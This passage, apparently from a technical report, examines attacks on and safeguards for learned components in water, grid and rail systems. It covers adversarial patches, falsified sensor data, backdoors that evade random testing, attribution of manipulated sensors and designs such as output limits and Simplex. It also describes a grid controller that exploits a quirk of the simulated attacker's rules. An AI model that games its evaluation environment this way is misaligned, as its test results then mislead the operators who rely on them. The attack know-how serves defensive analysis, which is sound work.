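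| Against the one-step attack | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Against the refined attack | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

The refined attack caused more violations than the one-step attack, with smaller falsifications. It pushed 44% of the altered readings to the maximum permitted error, compared with 92% for the one-step attack. An alarm triggered only by large errors would therefore miss more of the readings altered by the refined attack.

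Zero violations is an impressive result, and the agent trained against the refined attack also earned a slightly better reward than the standard agent when nobody attacked. But the standard agent was a weak starting point, since it allowed 650 violations even without an attack. Chung and Zhang tested the retrained agents only against the two methods used in training. An attacker who could falsify readings by 15%, or interfere with commands to the batteries, might still succeed.

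Adversarial training looks more promising for grid agents than for the water detectors, because a simulator can generate as many attacks as the training needs and compute their consequences. The training's success still depends on how well the simulated attacks match those a utility would face.

### Searching instead of learning

A utility worried about attacks on a learned controller could choose one that doesn't learn. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller, built for the 2026 edition of the grid competition on a network with 118 buses and 186 lines. Rules and optimisation methods propose actions, and the controller simulates the next ten minutes under each one and compares the predicted overloads and costs.

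The controller completed 189 of 208 one-week scenarios in the final test. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within a five-minute step.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in three places in earlier versions. A model that suggested extra actions improved the score too little for the tests to detect. The best model for ranking actions only matched the ranking rule they had written by hand. A model that chose actions directly got worse with training. They limit these conclusions to the models, inputs and training data they tried.

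Part of the success comes from a quirk of the competition's simulated attacker, which does not attack a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In a separate set of 764 scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. A real attacker would pick another line, and might benefit from the one already disconnected.

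However, the trick explains less of the result than one might infer from those numbers. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues stopped the controller from opening these lines, it still completed 679 of the 764 scenarios, compared with 706 with the trick and 152 for a policy of doing nothing. It coped with most of the 2,378 attacks in that run. This is decent evidence that learning isn't necessary for the task in this simulator, but the result can't be fairly compared with the KAIST agent's, because that agent faced a different grid and different attack rules.

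A controller with no learned parts can still be attacked through its inputs. Its search starts from reported line flows and uses a forecast of load and renewable output for the next hour. If those are false, the simulation won't match the real grid. Krame Kadurha and colleagues did not test false inputs, so it is unclear whether a search-based controller would resist them better than a learned one.

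### False load forecasts

These four grid studies also leave out attacks on load forecasting, for which grid operators already rely on machine learning. In principle, a false forecast could lead operators to schedule too little power. In a hypothetical example, a region will need 1,000 MW at six in the evening, but false temperature data make the model predict 920 MW. Operators schedule 920 MW and keep 50 MW in reserve, which leaves them 30 MW short.

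Whether customers lose power depends on how early the operators notice and how quickly spare power stations can start. If the load is already above the forecast by early afternoon, operators can start fast stations or buy power from neighbours, and the attack mainly costs money. If every spare station needs several hours to start, they may have to disconnect some customers.

### What a train driver looks for

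A train driver has to notice a person near the track and judge whether that person is about to step onto it. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed 33 German-speaking train drivers 15 still images taken from a train's point of view and asked how dangerous each situation was and what would make it more or less dangerous.

The drivers made 11,741 relevant statements, of which about 58% concerned the potential obstacle and 38% its surroundings, such as the train's speed, the light or a missing fence. When the obstacle was a person, the drivers also considered things they could not see, such as whether the person had heard the train, knew the rules or intended to cross. A track worker walking between two tracks got an average danger rating of 4.4 out of 10, while a child walking beside the track with a parent got 7.6. Both images show a person close to a train, so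 a model that only detects people could not distinguish the two.

Müller and Schmidt note that a driver may worry less about a car standing on a level crossing than about one approaching it at speed, because the standing car will be gone when the train arrives. They used the danger ratings only for rough comparison, since the right answer depends on the car's speed, which a still image doesn't show. The drivers also had plenty of time to think, so while the study is good evidence of what drivers know, it can't show how often they use that knowledge correctly in the few seconds available in a cab.

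*RailVQA* (2026) criticises existing research on machine perception for concentrating on low-level detection and often ignoring how fast a train can slow down. This omission is serious because a correct detection is useless if it comes too late for the train to brake.

### How well current models see the track

The RAIL-BENCH tests indicate how well models do even the narrower task. Bätz and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, with 100 as a perfect score. The table shows the best of their models before and after training on railway images. In these scores, a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

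| Object | Trained on general images | Also trained on railway images |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |

Training on railway images improved the scores for people and road vehicles as well as for signals, which suggests that models trained on ordinary street scenes don't transfer well to railways. Small and partly hidden objects remain difficult to detect. On a stricter measure averaged over all object types, the best model scored 39.6 on easy objects and 20.8 on hard ones.

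The results for vegetation are similar. The area the best model marked as vegetation matched the true area by 90% over whole images, but only by about 60% between the rails, where a fallen branch is most dangerous. The 60% figure comes from just 65 images.

A complete system could probably do better than these scores suggest, because a train's cameras capture the same object in many successive images and the train can also carry laser scanners. However, drivers in Müller and Schmidt's study gave their highest danger ratings to images of a fallen tree and a pram on the track. The vegetation test might cover the tree, but the pram fits none of the seven types in the object test.

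These failures occur without an attacker. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railway applications, distinguishes a model's accuracy on new data from its robustness, meaning that its output stays the same when someone or something disturbs the input. RAIL-BENCH measures only accuracy on new images. Robustness to weather has been studied to some extent. For example, *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models* (2023) tested a model with artificial snow and changed lighting.

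### Attacks on cameras

Few researchers seem to have published attacks on railway perception, but *Robustness evaluation of rail track detection models* (An, 2025) tests two that need no knowledge of a track detector's inner workings. It also tests simulated rain, snow and fog. The tests cover only finding the rails, so they give little evidence about whether someone could hide a person or a car from a train.

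The rest of the evidence has to come from road vehicles, where attacks usually involve a patch, which is a printed pattern or sticker that misleads the model. *The Translucent Patch* reports that a coloured film on the camera lens made Tesla's driver assistance system read a red traffic light as green. According to *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patch can also make a model misread parts of the scene outside the patch.

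Existing defences offer incomplete guarantees. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports certified accuracy, the share of images for which a model is provably right wherever an attacker puts a patch of limited size. For patches covering 2.4% of a road sign image, better training raised this share from 4.8% to 60.0%. Under the attacks actually tried, the model was right on 85.7% of images.

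It is reasonable to infer that railway cameras have the same basic weakness, because the models in RAIL-BENCH are of the same general types as those used on roads. How easily an attacker could exploit it is harder to infer, since trains need much longer to stop. Kageyama, in *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance*, points to the low friction between wheel and rail as a difference from cars. The braking distance is

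$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. At 120 km/h, a train that slows by 0.7 metres per second each second needs about 790 metres to stop. A car that slows ten times as hard needs about 80. To mislead the train before it is too late to brake, a patch has to work from ten times as far away, and with the same lens it would have to be ten times as wide to fill the same part of the image. This makes some attacks harder. It also makes honest detection harder, and a film on the lens works at any distance.

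Someone who can put up a patch beside an open track can also do something simpler and put an obstacle on the rails, which endangers trains with drivers as well. Deceiving the camera is more useful to an attacker who wants the result to look like an accident, or who can tamper with the lenses of many trains in one depot.

### Time to harm, safe states and remaining protection

The same model error rate can have very different consequences in the three sectors. The times below are rough estimates for a learned component that acts without an operator's approval.

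| | Water dosing | Grid switching | Driverless train on open track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from wrong output to harm | Often hours, while water passes through basins, filters and storage | Minutes, or less for a severe overload | Usually under a minute |
| Safe state | Stop treatment and supply stored water while it lasts | None for the grid as a whole | Stop the train |
| Remaining protection | Relays, later measurements, laboratory tests | Protective relays, separate power-flow calculations | Interlocking and train protection, which don't detect obstacles |

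A person can act as a check only if there is enough time. An operator can test a water sample and get the result before badly treated water leaves the plant. In the simulator that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, a line disconnects after more than three consecutive five-minute steps of overload, or immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. A dispatcher has time to test a recommendation only in the first case. In the braking example, a train attendant who noticed an obstacle 400 metres ahead could reduce the force of the collision but not prevent it.

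A train can stop almost anywhere, though preferably not in a tunnel. A power grid has no similar way to stop, because disconnecting everything would cause the blackout that operators are trying to avoid. A utility that distrusts its grid agent can switch it off, but a person or another system must immediately take over balancing the grid. Water is in between, because a plant can shut down for as long as its tanks last, but after that, falling pressure creates a new danger.

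A train's ability to stop helps only if something recognises the danger, so an attacker who hides an obstacle from the camera can prevent the train from braking. An attacker who only wants disruption can make the system detect obstacles that aren't there, because a train designed for caution stops when the detection is uncertain. Most such cases injure nobody, but a few false detections at rush hour could hold up a whole line.

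Protection that works independently of the model matters most where time is short. If a camera misreads a red signal as green, train protection should still apply the brakes, because it doesn't depend on the camera. Protective relays on a grid are also independent of a switching agent, but they protect the equipment rather than the supply of power. They disconnect overloaded lines, which can spread a failure that the agent started.

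A railway would have to build new protection against obstacles on open track. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) concludes that driverless freight trains could be safe enough with cameras alone if they combine at least three independent detection modules. If three detectors each miss one obstacle in 100, independently of one another, a train that brakes when any of them reports an obstacle would fail to brake for only one in a million.

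That calculation fails if the detectors miss the same obstacles. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Fog can blind three cameras at once, and three models trained on the same images may all have trouble with prams. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) note that patches made for one road-vehicle detector usually work poorly on others, so using different models gives some protection against deliberate attacks. They also propose an attack designed to carry over to unfamiliar models, and a railway that relies on three detectors would need to test them against such attacks.

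## How discrepancies are noticed, and how an opaque model hides them

A check can stop a wrong dose or switching action only if there is something to compare that dose or action with. An operator can compare the number on the screen with a water sample, and an anomaly detector compares each reading with its own prediction. Both look for a discrepancy, which is a mismatch between the plant's physical state, the state its instruments report and the state a decision is based on.

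### Three discrepancies in a dosing loop

In a hypothetical plant, water with a turbidity of 10 units needs 10 milligrams of coagulant per litre, and water with 40 units needs 20. A learned model reads the meters and recommends the dose.

When a reading is false, the plant's actual condition differs from what its instruments show. The river water has 40 units, but the meter shows 10, either because it is faulty or because an attacker has altered its signal. The model recommends 10 milligrams, which would be right for water at 10 units but is half the dose this water needs.

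When the model has learned a wrong rule, the readings are correct, but the rule is not the one the utility intended. Suppose all the storms in the training records came in winter. The utility wanted a model that raises the dose when the water is muddy, but got one that raises it only when the water is muddy and cold. Both rules give the same dose all winter. In the first summer storm, the meter correctly reads 40 units, but the model recommends only 12 milligrams because the water is warm.

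An unsupported recommendation is more definite than the evidence warrants. Suppose ash washes into the river after a forest fire, and the doses needed on the few vaguely similar days on record ranged from 12 to 25 milligrams. The model recommends 18, in the same format as on any other day. That dose may turn out to be right, but nobody should rely on it without a laboratory test.

A second meter or a sample taken by hand can reveal the false reading, but not the wrong rule, because the readings behind that dose are correct. An engineer would have to test the model on water that is both muddy and warm to find that rule. To spot the unsupported recommendation, someone has to check how many similar cases the records contain and how widely their doses vary.

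The detectors that researchers tested on the SWaT recordings are mainly meant to detect false readings. If a model underdoses in response to true readings, the normal relationships between readings may hold while water quality declines.

### What an operator can add

An operator can catch a false reading if he has evidence that didn't come from the instruments. For example, he might hear that a pump has stopped while the screen shows it running.

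Liberty, in *AI Month*, gives an example from 17 years of work at drilling facilities. A maintenance team had an authorised permit and completed certificates for the isolation, which shuts off a section of pipework so that people can open it safely. Before starting, the team walked along the pipes, compared them with the drawings and found that someone had isolated the wrong system. Opening the pipe could have released the contents of a live high-pressure system. In this account, which is one engineer's recollection, the paperwork was complete and consistent, so nobody could have found the mistake by rereading it.

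Knowledge of the plant helps even when the operator can see only the screen. An operator who remembers that the river turns brown a few hours after rain in the hills will distrust a clear-water reading at that time. A model can make the same connection only if its inputs include rainfall data.

The operator also needs the authority to stop the process. If he has to phone a manager before switching the dosing to manual, or expects blame if his suspicion proves wrong, he will hesitate longer and sometimes leave the dose unchanged.

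### Attention, skill and trust in automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. In what Bainbridge called the "classic" approach, the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. At an automated dosing plant, he takes over when the water is unusual, after weeks of choosing hardly any doses himself. Because the automatic doses were correct during those weeks, he also has little reason to keep checking them.

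The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead to omission errors, in which an operator misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which an operator follows wrong advice, for example by lowering the dose on the model's recommendation even though the water sample is cloudy.

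A small experiment suggests that omission and commission errors need separate remedies. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing a fault, while others were only told that this could happen. Those who had experienced a miss later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the others did, and made just as many commission errors.

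In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar supervisory task and varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. They found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. A utility that wants its operators to question a dosing model should probably let them experience wrong recommendations as well as missing alarms in training.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found no bias all tested domain experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias.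 The experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort. Their task was annotating data, however, so as evidence about professionals the experiment belongs with the less realistic studies.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

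These findings are compatible if workload matters more than expertise. An experienced operator with time and a personal stake in the water may be a good check on a dosing model, but a poor one on a night shift when he also has to deal with a burst main. A utility that introduces the model to cut staff makes this kind of overload more common.

Automation can also free attention. In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which compared three aids with manual control, participants with an aid did better at both their main task and a secondary one. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas and Chasparis, 2024) reports that AI support in a simulated control room lowered perceived workload and increased operators' awareness of the situation. These benefits are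 real, but an operator who feels less burdened can still accept a wrong dose. Security depends on how operators perform when the advice is wrong, and results from periods when it is right don't measure that.

### The Oldsmar incident

For two years, the standard example of an operator stopping an attack came from the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. On 5 February 2021, an operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which the plant uses to control acidity, rise sharply on the screen and immediately set it back. Good Morning America reported the sheriff's figures as about 100 parts per million before the change and 11,100 after.

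The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office announced in *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (2021) that an unknown person had accessed the plant's computer remotely at 8:00 a.m. and again at 1:30 p.m., the second time for three to five minutes. The morning access worried nobody because supervisors regularly logged in remotely. The sheriff said the public was never in danger. City officials said the system also had acidity alarms and the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers (KPBS, 2021).

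The story changed when Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) quoted Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the incident. He called it a "non-event" that took two minutes to resolve, and said an employee had clicked on the wrong buttons and then reported the error. He also said the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside.

The FBI was more cautious, telling CyberScoop for *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted cyber intrusion had started the incident. That statement does not rule out an intrusion, and the sheriff's office told WTSP that its investigation was still open.

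WaterISAC suggested early on that someone might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 in front of the two leftover zeros gives 11,100, the figure announced in 2021, and typing 110 gives 11,000, the figure in a later Idaho National Laboratory report cited by CyberScoop. The arithmetic fits a typing error well, but an attacker could also have entered either number.

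Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence about attackers but slightly better evidence about operators, because a person at the screen noticed the change and reversed it within minutes, whoever caused it. The change was very easy to notice, though, since the setting rose to more than a hundred times its normal value while he was watching. The incident involved no learned component, and if a model had chosen a dose 20% too low, the error would have been much harder for the operator to notice.

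### How a wrong output escapes notice

People who rely on an opaque model cannot see how it produced an output, so they cannot test whether the basis for it is sound. Opacity doesn't cause any of the three discrepancies, but it removes ways of noticing them, as with the model that had learned to raise the dose only for muddy, cold water.

When the summer storm arrives, the model's dose of 12 milligrams looks normal and triggers no alarm, because this plant's doses range from 8 to 25 milligrams over a year. The dose is wrong only for today's water, and no one can tell that from the number alone.

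An opaque model gives the operator only the dose, with no intermediate step to compare with the plant. If a colleague had chosen 12 milligrams, the operator could have asked why. If the colleague had answered that muddy water needs a high dose only when it is cold, the operator could have objected from experience.

K-water's software may be less opaque because it first sorts the raw water into one of ten types. If the control room displays the type, an operator who sees brown storm water classified as algae-rich can dispute the classification. How the software then works out a dose from the type and the readings could still be opaque.

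Testing before installation may not have revealed the problem either. Suppose summer storms affect one day in 500, and the utility tested the model on 100 randomly chosen days. The probability that the test included no such storm is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 0.82$$

so the model would probably have passed with an excellent score. If engineers could read the rule, they might have noticed the role of temperature without having a storm in the data. A backdoor can escape even a much larger random test, since its trigger need not occur in normal operation.

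Automatic correction can hide the problem for longer. If the plant raises the dose when it measures cloudiness in the treated water, the correction may supply most of the missing 8 milligrams. The water is soon acceptable, and the wrong rule remains in place until a storm is too severe for the correction. But an engineer who reviews the corrections may find that the system keeps adding coagulant on warm, muddy days, and so discover the wrong rule without understanding the model's internals.

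### Opacity, complexity and secrecy

CISA and its partners list lack of explainability and complexity as separate risks, and both differ from vendor secrecy. They link lack of explainability to errors that are hard to diagnose and to longer recovery times, and complexity to the additional parts a plant needs to use AI.

An engineer can read any line of a complex, 20,000-line PLC program and work out what it does. A utility can't inspect even a simple 200-row dosing table if the vendor keeps it sealed inside a product. A neural network can remain opaque even if the vendor hands over every number in it.

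A better contract can end secrecy, and engineering can deal with much of the complexity, but neither will provide readable reasons for a neural network's outputs. Secrecy can make this opacity harder to deal with, because some methods of explaining a model's outputs need access to its internal numbers. Thapa and colleagues note that AI security research often assumes transparent models that people can evaluate offline, whereas infrastructure operators have to keep running while they depend on black boxes.

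Learned models also differ in how opaque they are. With a nearest-neighbour model, one of the types K-water uses, an operator can see which past days a dose was based on and judge whether they resemble today. If the doses on those days range from 12 to 25 milligrams, the operator can see that the recommendation is weakly supported.

A utility may sometimes gain little accuracy by choosing an opaque model. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares several detectors on one dataset of attacks. Logistic regression, which gives each input a readable weight, classified 99.65% of cases correctly, compared with 99.93% for gradient-boosted trees and 98.22% for a language model. Scores this high suggest that the dataset was easy, so the gap could be wider on a harder one.

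### Finding the manipulated sensor

An attribution method estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. When a detector raises an alarm, such a method can rank the plant's sensors and actuators so the operator knows where to look first. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick told Communications of the ACM that the lack of explanations remains a major barrier to using learned detectors in real systems, although he expects these detectors to replace older methods.

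Earlier tests of attribution looked promising but used few attacks. One ranked the manipulated device among the top few for eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another covered only two attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used 156 manipulations, 67 from the SWaT and WADI recordings and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. They trained five kinds of detector and tried eight attribution methods, along with the simpler approach of ranking devices by their residuals.

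The table shows the results of the simpler approach at the moment of the first alarm, for the attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | Manipulated device ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD (distance from a signal's normal pattern) | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional neural network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU neural network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
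| LSTM neural network | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Even with the best detector, an operator who started with the first device on the list would have gone to the wrong place in six cases out of ten. The autoregressive model and PASAD probably do worst because they treat each signal separately, so they can't take account of how one device responds to another.

When Fung and colleagues applied the dedicated attribution methods at the first alarm, they did no better than residuals. The score was the manipulated device's place in the ranking divided by the number of devices, so that plants of different sizes could be compared. With the convolutional network, the average was 0.187 for residuals and between 0.224 and 0.257 for the three best attribution methods. In a plant with 51 devices, 0.187 means ninth or tenth place.

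Timing explains much of the difficulty in identifying the false reading. Suppose an attacker makes the turbidity reading too low. In the first seconds, the detector's input is still mostly normal readings, so an attribution method has little evidence for identifying the false one. Later, the resulting low coagulant dose has made the treated water cloudy and begun to clog the filters. Several true readings then look abnormal too, and the method may rank them above the false one.

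In one SWaT attack, a chemical sensor reported a false high value and the reverse-osmosis stage shut down. The sensor's own residual was too small to set off the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted. Attribution generally worked best for attacks detected between 50 and 99 time steps after they began, but only 10 of the convolutional network's 103 detections fell in that interval.

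When Fung and colleagues instead gave the attribution methods a stretch of data that began exactly with the attack, the results improved considerably. The average rank for LEMNA, a method developed for security software, fell from 0.246 to 0.112. LEMNA did about as well on attacks that the detector had missed. An operator doesn't know when an attack began, so this helps less during an incident than afterwards, when an engineer can try different starting times on archived data.

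Combining LEMNA, residuals and a third method gave better rankings than any single method, even when the starting time was unknown. But it remained hard to attribute small manipulations, or manipulations of devices with only a few fixed settings, such as a valve that is open or closed. An attacker can also make attribution harder by manipulating several devices at once. For LEMNA with the convolutional network, the average rank worsened from 0.070 with one manipulated device to 0.252 with several.

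A list of suspect devices can be useful even if it sometimes omits the manipulated one. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, mostly in security and engineering roles, to rate hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten devices that omitted the manipulated one 5% of the time scored 4.29, and one that omitted it 20% of the time scored 2.86. A list of all 34 devices, which never omits the manipulated one, scored 2.43. Seven people are too few for precise scores, but the preference for a short, reliable list is plausible.

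### Newer methods and explanations in words

Many attribution methods replace one sensor's readings with other values and observe how the model's output changes. In a treatment plant, this can create impossible situations, such as full flow through a closed valve, for which the output isn't very informative. Standard methods also rate devices individually and neglect the interactions between sensors and actuators, a related problem that *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) addresses with a factorization-machine method.

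Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, take the replacement values from normal periods when the rest of the plant was in a similar state. The contribution of sensor $j$ is

$$\hat{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[f(W) - f(W_{j,k})\Big]$$

where $W$ is a window of recent readings, $f$ is the detector's anomaly score, and $W_{j,k}$ is the same window with sensor $j$'s readings replaced by those from the $k$-th similar normal period. Mishra and colleagues use three such periods.

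Suppose the anomaly score is 9. Replacing the current turbidity readings with those from three similar periods lowers the score to 1, 2 and 3, so the turbidity meter's contribution is the average drop, 7. Replacing the flow readings in the same way gives scores of 8, 9 and 9, an average drop of about 0.3. The operator should therefore look at the turbidity meter first.

On SWaT, the better version of the method placed 53.7% of the manipulated devices in its top three, compared with 39.3% for the best earlier method tested and 5.5% for a standard version of SHAP, a widely used attribution method. About 31% of the manipulated devices were still missing from its top ten. These figures aren't comparable with those of Fung and colleagues, because Mishra and colleagues average over windows of readings, which gives long attacks more weight than short ones. They also report that the method consistently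 found the causes of artificial faults in data from a working blast furnace.

Another approach adds knowledge of how the plant's devices depend on each other. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) applies a graph of these dependencies to an attack in which a tank's level sensor constantly reports a low value until the tank overflows. The links in the graph have no direction, so an engineer still needs to know the control logic to tell the cause from its consequences.

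A language model can explain its decision in sentences, which are easier to read than a ranking but may not reflect how it reached the decision. In the energy study, every explanation quoted evidence that was in the input, and the researchers found no explanation that contradicted its verdict. They then edited the inputs and reran the classifier to test whether the cited evidence affected the decision. Only 7.72% of explanations passed when the test required the score to change by at least 0.01, and 1.68% when it required 0.02. An operator who read these explanations would see accurate quotations and could easily conclude, without good grounds, that he knew why the alarm had gone off.

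### False data and readable rules

A simple rule also accepts false data, so a vendor could object that this criticism is unfair to learned models. In the invented plant, an engineer could write the rule "add 20 to the turbidity and divide by 3", which gives 10 milligrams for 10 units and 20 for 40. If the meter reports 10 when the water has 40, the rule gives 10 milligrams instead of 20. The operator can repeat the calculation, but he will find it correct, which might reassure him.

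The reply is right about false readings. *SRLR* (2025) describes a method that recovers readable formulas from PLC data and raises an alarm when the plant departs from them. On SWaT, the method missed far fewer attacks than the deep-learning detectors it was compared with. But some attacks leave every formula satisfied, because the false sensor value neither controls an output nor has a fixed relationship with an actuator. In one case, the sensor even appeared in a valve's formula, but falsifying its reading didn't change the valve's predicted position.

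The reply doesn't work for wrong rules. An engineer who reads "muddy and cold" in a formula can object before the first summer storm, but would probably not find the same condition spread across hundreds of decision trees. A readable rule also helps somewhat with false readings, because it shows which meter the dose depends on, and so where to take a sample. With an opaque model, the operator has to rely on attribution to identify that meter.

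Identifying the false reading itself requires a second source of information. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) uses signals from a research reactor and includes rules that compare the reported rate of change in the neutron count with a separately calculated rate. An attacker would have to falsify both consistently. The paper also cautions that an anomaly found this way isn't necessarily false data and that people have to analyse it further.

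### The arithmetic of false alarms

Operators have limited time for such analysis, and a detector can easily use it up. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of the readings that an attack affects and for 1% of normal readings, and that attacks affect one reading in 100,000. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.00095$$

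where $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $p$ the share of affected readings. About one alarm in 1,050 is real. The detector is fairly accurate, but normal readings are so much more common that 1% of them far outnumber the affected ones.

With one reading a minute, the plant gets about 14 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator spends more than two hours a day on them. Attacks are likely to affect many readings in a row. If each attack lasts 30 minutes and one reading in 100,000 is affected, the plant is attacked once every five or six years, with about 30,000 false alarms in between.

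An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, so laziness would not be a fair explanation for his inattention. Three of the seven people Fung and colleagues surveyed mentioned false alarms as a problem, and the survey describes the resulting searches as "wild goose chases". CISA and its partners warn that AI alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further human error.

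For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 105,000. A utility could get closer to that rate by alerting the operator only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen only about once in two years. This would delay the alert by two minutes, which hardly matters for coagulant but could be too long for an overloaded power line.

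False alarms are often not independent. A dirty meter stays dirty, so it can produce three alarms in a row as easily as one, and the operator still has to inspect it.

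## Designs that limit what a learned component can do

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast two ways to make a system with an AI element dependable. Engineers can guard the element with simpler systems that they understand almost completely, or they can seek confidence in the element itself, for example through better training data and more testing. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these approaches as the two ends of a spectrum and concentrate on the first.

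One reason to limit what a learned component can do is that testing alone gives little confidence in it. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, its chance of running another 1,000 without failing is about even. The standard for airliners is roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take about 115,000 years. Hours without failure are even weaker evidence that a system can withstand attacks, because an attacker picks the inputs that make the model fail.

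A guard of this kind has to check safety without using AI. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. Neither system needs information about why the AI chose a particular course.

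### Output limits and independent safety functions

The simplest design restricts the component's output to a fixed range. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with learned parts, lists hardcoded ranges of acceptable values among the common "guardrails". In the invented dosing plant, where doses vary from 8 to 25 milligrams per litre over a year, a few lines of code in the PLC could reject any dose outside that range. This would block an extreme dose whether it came from a false reading, poisoned training data or a replaced model file, but it would still allow a dose of 10 milligrams per litre on a day when the water needs 20.

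A tighter limit can vary with the condition of the water. Suppose the utility lets the model set a dose at most 20% above or below the one given by the simple formula, which adds 20 to the turbidity and divides by 3. For storm water with a turbidity of 40, the formula gives 20 milligrams, so the model must stay between 16 and 24. The model that had learned to raise the dose only for cold, muddy water would give 16 milligrams in a summer storm instead of 12.

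But the formula uses the turbidity meter. If an attacker makes the meter read 10, the permitted range moves to between 8 and 12 milligrams. Even if the model detected the storm from the other sensors and recommended the correct dose of 20, the limit would block it. When a limit and a model share a sensor, falsifying that sensor can make the limit block a correct recommendation.

Critics of tight limits object that they remove the benefit of the model. This is true in the extreme case, since a model that may never depart from the formula adds nothing. The effect of a looser limit depends on where the benefit comes from. K-water's reported chemical savings of 4% to 14% would fit within a 20% range on average, but much of the benefit may come from a few unusual days that require larger departures.

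An independent safety function, such as the acidity relay on the dosing pump, protects against some failures of the controller as well as the model. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires such a mechanism to be sufficiently independent of the learned component. Engineers must look for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, where one part causes the other to fail, and remove the causes. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, but must build the safety mechanism to the integrity level that the component would otherwise have needed.

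In 2026, attackers who changed controllers' programs also disabled critical shutdowns. An attacker with access to the PLC could change a limit stored there, but a separately wired relay with its own acidity sensor and no network connection should keep working.

However, the relay measures only acidity, and badly treated water can have acceptable acidity. Its intervention is also crude, because the plant cannot treat water properly with the dosing pump off. Nuclear power stations also rely on a crude intervention, shutdown, but they make it rarer by adding a layer before it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that guarantees safety if both fail. A dosing plant could similarly put output limits between the model and the relay.

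### Switching to a simpler controller

Under the Simplex design, a learned controller runs the process until a decision module switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. Damare, Roy and colleagues tested this design in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), using a simulated microgrid (a small local power grid) with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage and frequency in response to changes in power.

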